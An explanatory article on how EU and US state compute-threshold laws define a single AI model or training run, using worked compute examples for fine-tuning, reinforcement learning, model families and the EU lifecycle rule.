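# What counts as one AI model or one training run under compute-threshold laws

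## Why a compute threshold needs a definition of "model"

A compute threshold attaches legal duties to an AI model once its training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 operations, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. Applying a threshold requires a method for counting operations and a decision about which operations belong in the same total. The counting method is fairly well established, but the decision is much less settled because developers now build models in stages, branch them into variants, merge the variants and build on one another's work, while the laws mostly treat "a model" as one object with one training history.

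Legislators chose compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a developer can estimate the amount before training begins, and an outsider can check that figure against the hardware. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends using a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, since compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

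### How developers make a large model

A large language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. The computer predicts the next token by doing multiplications and additions with the weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions improve.

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage. The weights start at random values. The training program runs through a very large body of text, compares the model's prediction of each token with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly.

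After pre-training, developers refine the model in stages collectively called post-training. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

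Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. A checkpoint can serve as a backup, become a product, or be the starting point of another training run. Most of the difficulties with counting arise from this last use.

Until recently, post-training could be left out of a compute count without much error, because it used far less compute than pre-training. That is changing. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (the JRC study), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. They add that they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier.

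### Counting the operations

The unit of the count is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. It measures a total, as miles measure the length of a drive; the speed of a chip is a different quantity, in operations per second. For a single training run there is a standard estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (all of them in some designs, only some in others), and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

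Training a model with 1 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^23 FLOP. With the same text, a model with 100 billion weights takes about 10^25 FLOP and one with a trillion weights about 10^26. These are the three figures that matter in current law. The smallest example is realistic. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission looked at eight reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion weights, and their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

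A developer can also estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully they were used. The Commission accepts either approach and asks for an estimate within 30%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

Both methods yield a compute figure for whichever run or runs the developer includes, but they don't determine which runs should be included. Practice and law already differ on this. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs and post-training. A newspaper figure for a model's compute may therefore be well below the figure a regulator would want.

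### The laws and where they draw the line

As of December 2026 the relevant instruments are these.

- The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports, and its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
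- A lower EU figure, 10^23 FLOP, is an indicative criterion for whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video is "general-purpose" at all. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind anyone legally, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The law firm update Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the current figure in July 2026.
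- California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It has been in effect since 1 January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act has the same 10^26 definition. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) records, and it replaced an earlier text that many older summaries still describe. The act is law but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Registration for large developers is already open, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).
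- Illinois's SB 315 also uses 10^26 and starts on the same day as New York's act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its audit requirement follows a year later, as DLA Piper (2026) notes.
- California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million to train. It had an explicit rule for descendants: a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations became a distinct covered model, and one fine-tuned with less remained a derivative.
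- Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, was the first compute threshold in practice and required reports to the federal government above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on taking office in 2025.

No federal figure has replaced the revoked one. A 2026 executive order on frontier models lets the director of the National Security Agency decide the amount of compute, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*.

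A developer's duties in the EU depend on which compute threshold its model crosses. Above 10^23 FLOP, the provider must keep technical records, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing such risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

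The American laws rely mainly on disclosure. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California imposes similar duties but allows 15 days for most incident reports and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

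### One family tree, four totals

How a law adds up a model's compute matters much less for models far above the threshold, but some of the most capable models are close to the American threshold or under it. Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. The article did not make clear whether that figure covered post-training, but according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a later clarification on Twitter, it does. In Europe, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months.

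In a hypothetical case, a developer pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. From the base model's last checkpoint, it trains a chat model with another 1 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning and a coding model with another 1.5 × 10^25. It averages the weights of the chat and coding models, number by number, and releases the result. It also sells a small model under the same brand name, which it trained separately from random weights with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It has used a further 6 × 10^25 FLOP on a video model and on experiments that led to no product.

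Has this developer trained a model with more than 10^26 operations? There are at least four units in which to count.

| Unit of counting | What goes into the total | Total in the example | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | One continuous process of adjusting one set of weights | 8 × 10^25 for the largest run | No |
| Lineage | Every run from which one set of weights descends | 9 × 10^25 (chat), 9.5 × 10^25 (coding), 1.05 × 10^26 (merged) | Only the merged model |
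| Model family | Every run behind the models released under one name or generation | 1.35 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Developer | Everything one developer trains | 1.95 × 10^26 | Yes |

The oddest result is in the lineage row. On this reading, averaging two sets of weights puts the developer over the threshold, even though it takes almost no compute. The row counts the shared base model only once. Adding the chat model's total to the coding model's would count it twice and give 1.85 × 10^26.

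At the European threshold of 10^25, the developer of the same tree is covered whatever the unit, because the base model alone is at eight times the threshold. The unit still affects how many models the developer must answer for. Counting by lineage gives five sets of weights above 10^25 in the tree and its small sibling, while counting by family gives one model. A wider unit raises the compute total and lowers the number of separate models, so it can bring more developers under a law while leaving each with fewer evaluations or reports to produce. I don't expect a single unit to work equally well for deciding which developers are covered and how much each must do.

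All of the enacted laws count more than a single training run. California's definition, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces and New York's act repeats, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This is closest to counting by lineage. It works when each model derives from one earlier model, but it doesn't specify how to count a model derived from two. The EU's approach falls between lineage and family, since the Commission's guidelines treat development from the start of pre-training onwards as the lifecycle of one model. No law on the list adds up everything a developer trains; the states consider the whole company only when they measure its revenue.

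Erben and colleagues, outside advisers to the EU, write that the concept of a discrete "model" "becomes increasingly ambiguous" as training methods advance. They ask when fine-tuning creates a new model and how to classify a model that contains parts of others. They find "training run" similarly ambiguous, because some developers now train continuously or in many stages. Their study represents their own views, not the Commission's, although the pool of experts behind it also contributed to the guidelines. They acknowledge that few companies had published details of how they trained their reasoning models, so much of the advice rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees.

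They propose that developers count, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the weights of a deployed model, and exclude computation only under clear criteria. They doubt that regulators can write a separate rule for every technique, since new ones may appear within a year, and they warn that each definition gives developers an incentive to build systems that meet its wording but avoid its purpose. The same objection applies to the default. It largely settles which operations count towards a deployed model, but a developer still has to know how to tell one deployed model from the next.

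## Adding up the stages from the first training run to the released model

In the simplest case, one developer pre-trains a base model, refines it in further stages and releases the result, with one set of weights and no branching. Even here, the compute total depends on whether the law counts each run alone, so that the developer compares its largest run with the threshold, or adds the stages together. A developer that pre-trains with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning is under California's threshold of 10^26 if each run counts alone, but over it if the stages are added together, because the sum is 1.1 × 10^26.

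The laws now in force add up the compute from the training stages, but Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether to do so. How much this matters depends on how much compute developers use after pre-training.

### How large post-training has become

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 article by writers from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI. Adding the later stages raised the total by about a tenth at most. This barely changed with the first reasoning models, which were trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *How well does RL scale?* puts their training compute at about 1.01 times that of the base model.

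Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI guesses that reasoning training for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, its probable base. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the figure is about a fifth. Epoch AI also estimates that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a reinforcement learning stage one-tenth the size of pre-training would catch up with it in four to seven months, and would become the larger stage if the growth continued.

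Public figures do not make clear whether that has happened at the leading companies. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pre-training. Seven months later, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the labs were concentrating on scaling it up and getting major gains from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides some experimental support for a larger share. It tested ways of dividing a fixed compute budget between the two stages. Extra pre-training was the better use of small budgets, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose as budgets grew.

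The highest published share of compute for the later training stages comes from a company that did not pre-train its own base model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the compute in that coding model went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Taken at face value, this means the later stages used between five and six times as much compute as the base. The figure is a poor guide to companies that pre-train very large models themselves, but it means post-training can no longer be assumed to use only a small part of the total compute.

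Shares of cost or chip time can also mislead, because the legal thresholds are measured in operations. In a 2026 analysis of research and training compute, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating text. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that splits its chip-hours evenly between the two stages performs about a third of its operations in reinforcement learning.

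### The gap in Executive Order 14110

The order applied to any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Epoch AI reads the order as adding pre-training and post-training compute together, which is a natural enough reading of "trained using". The Commerce Department was supposed to replace this wording with detailed technical conditions within 90 days but had not done so when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote. No known model had passed 10^26 by then, so the ambiguity had little practical effect while the order lasted.

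In their example, a developer could have avoided reporting duties by continuing to train an existing model. The developer owns Model A, which is below the threshold, and wants a more capable model. Training a new Model B from scratch would cross the threshold and bring reporting duties. The developer can instead train Model A further on general-purpose data, with compute that is below the threshold by itself but takes the combined total above it. If each run counts alone, the developer has no duties, although the finished weights have had as much training as Model B's would have.

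A developer can easily call the second run "fine-tuning" because, as Pistillo and Villalobos explain, pre-training and fine-tuning rely on the same basic operations. They differ in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect. There is also no natural limit to how many runs a developer could chain together. Three consecutive runs of 9 × 10^25, for example, would total 2.7 × 10^26 without any single run exceeding the threshold.

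California's vetoed SB 1047 would have closed only part of this gap. Its rule for fine-tuned models apparently applied only if the starting model was already above 10^26. A first run of 7 × 10^25 followed by 4 × 10^25 of fine-tuning would not have been covered, even though the second stage exceeded the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25.

### The proposal to count fine-tuning above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos consider it impractical to add up the compute from every stage. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and many people do it. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model, whether all at once or in several rounds.

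The 15% comes from asking how much extra compute it takes to improve a model detectably. The measure is loss, which is the model's average error when it predicts text. Using data from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which examined how loss falls as compute rises, they estimate that loss varies by about 1% through chance. A fall of about 2% would then be enough for 95% confidence that the model had improved. They take loss to fall in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so the compute has to grow by a factor of

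0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The 14.4% figure is less reliable than its decimal place implies. In the Chinchilla formula, the exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the part of the loss that more compute can remove. Total loss also includes a constant floor, so reducing the total by 2% takes much more than 14.4% extra compute. That would support a higher cutoff.

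Evidence from reasoning models supports a lower threshold. Between GPT-4o and o1, scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, according to Epoch AI. Some of this came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, but the extra training probably used under 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so a 15% rule would not have counted it. Loss is also the wrong measure of this kind of gain. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's December article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives GPT-4o and o1 almost identical pre-training loss but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves note an exception in which 0.1 to 1% of the pre-training compute drastically improved performance.

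In practice the cutoff would change few results. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it differs from plain addition only when the first run used between about 8.7 × 10^25 and 10^26. A smaller first run can reach the threshold only with fine-tuning of more than 15%, which counts under either rule, and a larger one has already crossed it. The proposal therefore mainly helps developers just below the threshold, who could otherwise cross it with minor fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a wider effect, writing that the rule would bring in models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but this doesn't follow from the rule as they state it. Adding 15% to such a model's compute brings it to about 1.7 × 10^25, which is 8.3 × 10^25 short of the American threshold.

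### California's sentence, word by word

SB 53, whose definitions CounselStack reproduces, keeps the executive order's phrase about the quantity of computing power almost unchanged. The next paragraph of the definition adds that, besides the original run, the total "shall include" the compute for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and counts as a frontier model.

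The definitions section does not explain the word "material", and its place in the sentence allows two readings. On the first, "any" fine-tuning or reinforcement learning counts, however slight, and only other kinds of modification have to be material. On the second, the word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are examples of material modifications, so trivial amounts don't count. A single trivial change uses so little compute that the choice of reading affects only models extremely close to the threshold. The choice matters more for a long series of small updates, because each might be immaterial while the total is large, and the sentence has no equivalent of Pistillo and Villalobos's rule for instalments. The first reading avoids this problem and seems better.

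*"The developer."* When one company does all the training, these words cause no trouble. They become difficult once a second company fine-tunes the model.

The sentence in SB 53 on counting compute refers to "a preceding foundation model." The law defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Both a base model and the chat model made from it qualify, so the sentence can apply again at each later stage. It is harder to apply if the early training was narrow. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^25 operations training a model that handles only one kind of scientific data, then trains the same weights on general text with 8 × 10^25 operations. The first model was arguably not a foundation model. If "the original training run" means the general one, it is unclear whether the earlier 3 × 10^25 operations count toward the total.

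The words "shall include" set a minimum and do not obviously exclude compute that is not on the list. The largest item missing from the list is synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Epoch AI gives the admittedly extreme example of Microsoft's phi-4, for which generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. A Californian developer that uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 for data generation can argue that its total is 8.5 × 10^25. A regulator could answer that the list is open and the total is 1.05 × 10^26.

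### The European rule: what contributed to capabilities

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This criterion is based on the purpose of the compute, unlike California's list of kinds of training.

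Pistillo and Villalobos were unsure whether "cumulative" included all fine-tuning or only fine-tuning above some level of relevance. The European Commission's later 2025 guidelines set no minimum. Under these guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to updating the weights. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning therefore totals 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold even though neither run reaches it alone.

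Under the guidelines, a provider also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples it discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. It does not have to count compute used for generating publicly accessible data, for safety testing, or for experiments whose only contribution was what staff learned from them.

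Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts at a task. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides reinforcement learning compute into three parts: generating the attempts, scoring them, and updating the weights. In Europe, the updates plainly count. The attempts should count too, both under the general rule and by analogy with discarded synthetic data. Scoring is less certain. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model (a separate model that grades attempts), but its list of exclusions does not mention running one. The general rule suggests that running one counts, since the grades steer the training. California's law refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers all three parts.

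The Commission uses a narrower count for the lower threshold of 10^23. This count includes only compute that directly contributes to weight updates, so one model can have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported figure, which can matter as much as these distinctions near a threshold. If the true total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer could honestly estimate 8.5 × 10^24, which is within that margin but below the threshold. In the European example, the whole fine-tuning stage is smaller than the permitted error.

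### When the model crosses the line

When the stages are counted together, a model can cross a threshold during post-training. The European example crosses it halfway through fine-tuning, when that stage has used 1 × 10^24 FLOP. The Californian example crosses it three-quarters of the way through reinforcement learning, when that stage has used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The legal consequences can begin much earlier, because planned compute matters under both laws.

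The European Commission expects providers to estimate the cumulative total before they start the large pre-training run. If the developer plans both stages, its estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 and it must notify the Commission within two weeks, perhaps before training has begun. If it plans only the first stage, it must keep monitoring its compute use, and the two weeks start when it becomes known that the total will pass the threshold. The systemic-risk duties begin when the model actually meets the condition.

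California defines a frontier developer separately from a frontier model. A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. A company that plans to use 7 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 4 × 10^25 in a second stage is therefore arguably a frontier developer from the first day of pre-training, months before it has a model above 10^26. A company that makes the same model but decides on the second stage only after seeing the results of the first becomes one later, because it didn't initially intend to use enough compute. The evidence of what each company intended will mostly be in internal compute budgets.

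### Training without a clear start or end

A developer that stops a run, saves a checkpoint and resumes a month later may have done one run or two, but the summed compute is the same. The names of the stages also no longer matter under summing, which is useful because they are losing their meaning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared training in separate stages with a unified method that mixes ordinary training text into the reinforcement-learning updates. Unified training did better at most compute budgets, though staged training was competitive at mid-sized ones. A unified run has no point at which pre-training stops and fine-tuning begins, so a rule like the 15% proposal has no "original" compute from which to take a percentage.

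Developers may have reasons besides performance to blur the stages. Kaplan was discussing limits based on pre-training loss, which don't cover reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, he warned that a cap on pre-training would push labs towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, and could lead them to move ordinary next-token training into that later stage. Labs would gain nothing from this move under a rule that added up both stages.

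The total also needs a defined start and end. The European Commission starts a model's lifecycle at the "large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds general capabilities, and allows for smaller experimental runs before it. This works as long as one run is obviously the large one. The end is harder to define. Recital 111 refers to enhancement "prior to deployment", which suits a model that a developer finishes and then releases, but Cursor trains Composer on interactions with its users and ships an improved checkpoint several times a day. Pre-training may also be becoming continuous. A commenter on backslashN's post infers from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably still pre-training existing models, though this is an outsider's guess.

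The Commission treats a provider's further development of a model, before or after release, as part of the same lifecycle, so the compute it uses adds to the model's total. Providers are told to monitor that total throughout. The words "any subsequent" in California's law have a similar effect. Under either law, the total for a continuously trained model can only rise. A model that stands at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and receives another 10^23 a day will reach California's threshold after 100 days, and the checkpoint that crosses it may hardly differ from the one released that morning.

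## Versions and model families: when variants are one model

Developers usually release updates, specialised variants and several sizes, often under one brand name that gives little indication of how the weights are related. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* introduces "a new family of three models" called Sol, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* introduces new versions of Sol and Luna under the same names. A regulator could count these as one, three or five models, depending on the definition.

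The count depends on how the variants are related:

- *Successive versions.* The developer releases a model, trains it further and releases the result as an update.
- *Siblings.* The developer trains two or more variants from the same base model, such as a chat model and a coding model.
- *Separate sizes.* The developer trains a large model and a small one in separate runs, each from random weights. They share a name, and usually much of their data and design, but no weights.

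### How much compute each variant carries

Training compute adds up across successive versions, just as it does across the training stages of a single model. How to count it is less obvious for sibling models because their histories overlap. In the family tree described earlier, the totals for the chat model and the coding model each include all 8 × 10^25 FLOP from their shared base.

Counting the base model's full training compute toward each sibling is not double counting, because nobody adds the two totals together. Both siblings start from weights shaped by all of that training. Dividing the base's compute among the siblings would also let developers avoid the law. A developer with a base model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP could make four variants, attribute 5 × 10^25 to each and have no model above California's threshold, although the division would not make any variant less capable.

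Models of different sizes in one family are counted separately. Suppose a developer trains models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens each. The standard formula gives about 7.2 × 10^23, 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The sum is 4.3 × 10^25, but no set of weights has had that much training. In the EU, all three are above the 10^23 line for general-purpose models, and only the largest is above 10^25. California's wording leads to the same method, since it adds the compute a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model" and none of these models is a modification of another. If the small model was trained on the large one's outputs, there is a further question of whether the large model's training compute counts toward the small model's total.

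Nested models fall between siblings and separate sizes. One training run produces a large network that contains a smaller, usable one, as with Google's Gemma 3n. Suppose such a run takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the inner network has half the weights. Entering only those weights in the formula gives 6 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. However, the run trained the inner and outer weights together, so the better figure for both sizes is the full 1.2 × 10^25. Because both sizes come from one pre-training run, they are also a single model under the European Commission's approach.

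### Adding up a whole family

One argument for adding up the compute used for everything sold under one name is that a developer can divide its work among several models. It could train three models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, for coding, science and conversation, and sell them as a single product line. None would reach 10^26 FLOP, although the developer would have used 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in total and its customers would get the benefit of all three. Work on one model may also have improved later ones, since a developer learns from each run how to do the next one better.

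A name is a poor legal boundary, though, because the developer could rebrand two of the three models and bring each family's total back under the threshold. The total also rises with the number of products, whatever their capability, so thirty small models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would total 1.2 × 10^26. The Commission's guidelines already exclude compute that helps a model only indirectly, through what staff learned from that compute. None of the enacted laws adds up compute by brand name.

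A definition of a model family based on a shared base model is harder to manipulate, because a developer can't change which base model a variant came from by renaming it. The Commission's approach is close to this.

### The Commission's lifecycle rule

The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets "model" broadly and ties the term to a lifecycle. Applying the rule takes three steps.

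1. Find the "large pre-training run", which a footnote defines as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds the model's general capabilities.
2. Start the model's lifecycle at the beginning of that run.
3. Treat everything the same provider then develops from it as the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. Work that someone else does on the provider's behalf also belongs to that model.

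Changes by an independent firm fall under a separate rule.

This was still the Commission's approach in late 2026. The Commission's own page dates its guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown gives two different dates in 2026, but its description matches the 2025 text, so its dates are probably mistakes rather than evidence of a revision.

Suppose a provider releases a model in March, trains it further and releases the result in September under a different name. The two releases count as one model because the rule does not depend on the name.

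The Commission treats a model as the same model even after its provider retrains it heavily. For example, a provider might pre-train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and later use 6 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The second stage is three times as large as the first and may change the model's abilities enormously, but the result is still the same model. Likewise, if Moonshot had itself done the training that turned Kimi K2.5 into Cursor's Composer 2.5, the Commission would regard the two as one model.

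The Commission apparently considered a stricter rule. Clifford Chance's briefing *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) reports that earlier working documents treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, the reinforcement learning would have far exceeded that limit of about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The final guidelines apply the one-third test only to modifications by other firms. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, summarises the position for the original provider's later development as "never a new model".

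If the provider starts a second large pre-training run from random weights, the result is a new model, even if it has the same name and design as the old one. Clifford Chance describes a new large pre-training run as the exception to the lifecycle rule.

The exception becomes unclear when the second run starts from existing weights. Suppose the provider takes its model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it on a large new collection of general text with another 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This run fits the footnote's description of a large pre-training run, since it uses a large amount of data to build general capabilities. It is also "subsequent development" of an existing model. The guidelines set no minimum size for a "large" run and don't explain which description takes priority. The words "any subsequent development" favour treating the result as the same model. If that is right, a provider can avoid having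 a new model by reusing old weights.

The rule is also unclear about sibling models that are individually below a threshold. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then trains a chat model and a coding model from it with 1.2 × 10^24 each. Each sibling has a total of 9.2 × 10^24. But if both belong to one model, and the provider must count all compute that contributed to that model's capabilities, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 and the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The guidelines don't discuss branches. The broad definition of "model" supports counting the siblings together, but counting them separately fits the purpose of the threshold better, because the chat training did nothing for the coding model and neither set of weights has had more than 10^25 FLOP of training.

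### What changes when variants are one model

Treating versions as one model reduces the provider's paperwork, because it must prepare the technical documentation and the summary of training content once per model. A provider with ten versions from one pre-training run therefore maintains one set of documents, instead of the ten it would need for separately trained models. According to Clifford Chance, a provider that trains a model on additional data updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A single copyright policy can cover everything the provider sells.

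Under the lifecycle rule, providers of models above 10^25 FLOP must keep assessing risk throughout the model's lifecycle, including for later versions. The European Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Releasing a much stronger version would presumably be such a decision. The main difference between a new version and a new model is that, for a new version, the provider can build on its earlier assessment instead of starting again.

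The same logic applies to exemptions. If a provider rebuts the presumption of systemic risk, the decision covers the model, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A provider that obtains an exemption for a weak model and then greatly improves it through reinforcement learning could not rely on the old decision, even though the model still counts as the same one.

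### The extra time until August 2027

In practice, the lifecycle rule affects older models most. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, when the duties began. Under the guidelines, this deadline covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

Suppose a provider released a model in May 2025 and releases a much more capable version in December 2026. Because both come from the same large pre-training run, the provider has until August 2027 to comply for the new version too. A competitor that releases an equally capable model the same day, but from a new pre-training run, must comply immediately. Clifford Chance wrote only that the lifecycle rule would "lend weight to an argument" for the longer deadline, and advised companies to weigh all the available guidance. The guidelines' sentence about the entire lifecycle makes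 the argument quite strong, though the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

The deadline depends on when the provider placed the model on the market. A base model that finished training in early 2025 but stayed inside the company until September gets no extra time. If the provider had released even one version in July, all later versions would qualify for it.

The European Commission does not require providers of older models to retrain them, or make them unlearn material, where this is impossible for past actions, where some information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be disproportionately burdensome. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps. The Commission's *General FAQ* applies the same approach to training summaries.

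The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed several duties for high-risk systems, but according to Mayer Brown's account of the changes, the date for older general-purpose models is still 2 August 2027.

### How developers have classified their own releases

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. Open Future, a group that campaigns on digital policy, treated it as a new model in the opinion article *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) and criticised OpenAI for not publishing a proper training summary. It made the same complaint about Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* also found no summaries on the official template from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

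GPT-5's status depends on its pre-training run as well as its release date. If OpenAI built it from the same large pre-training run as a model already on the EU market, OpenAI would have until August 2027 to comply. If GPT-5 came from a new run, OpenAI's duties applied from the day of release. Open Future's article doesn't address how OpenAI trained the model.

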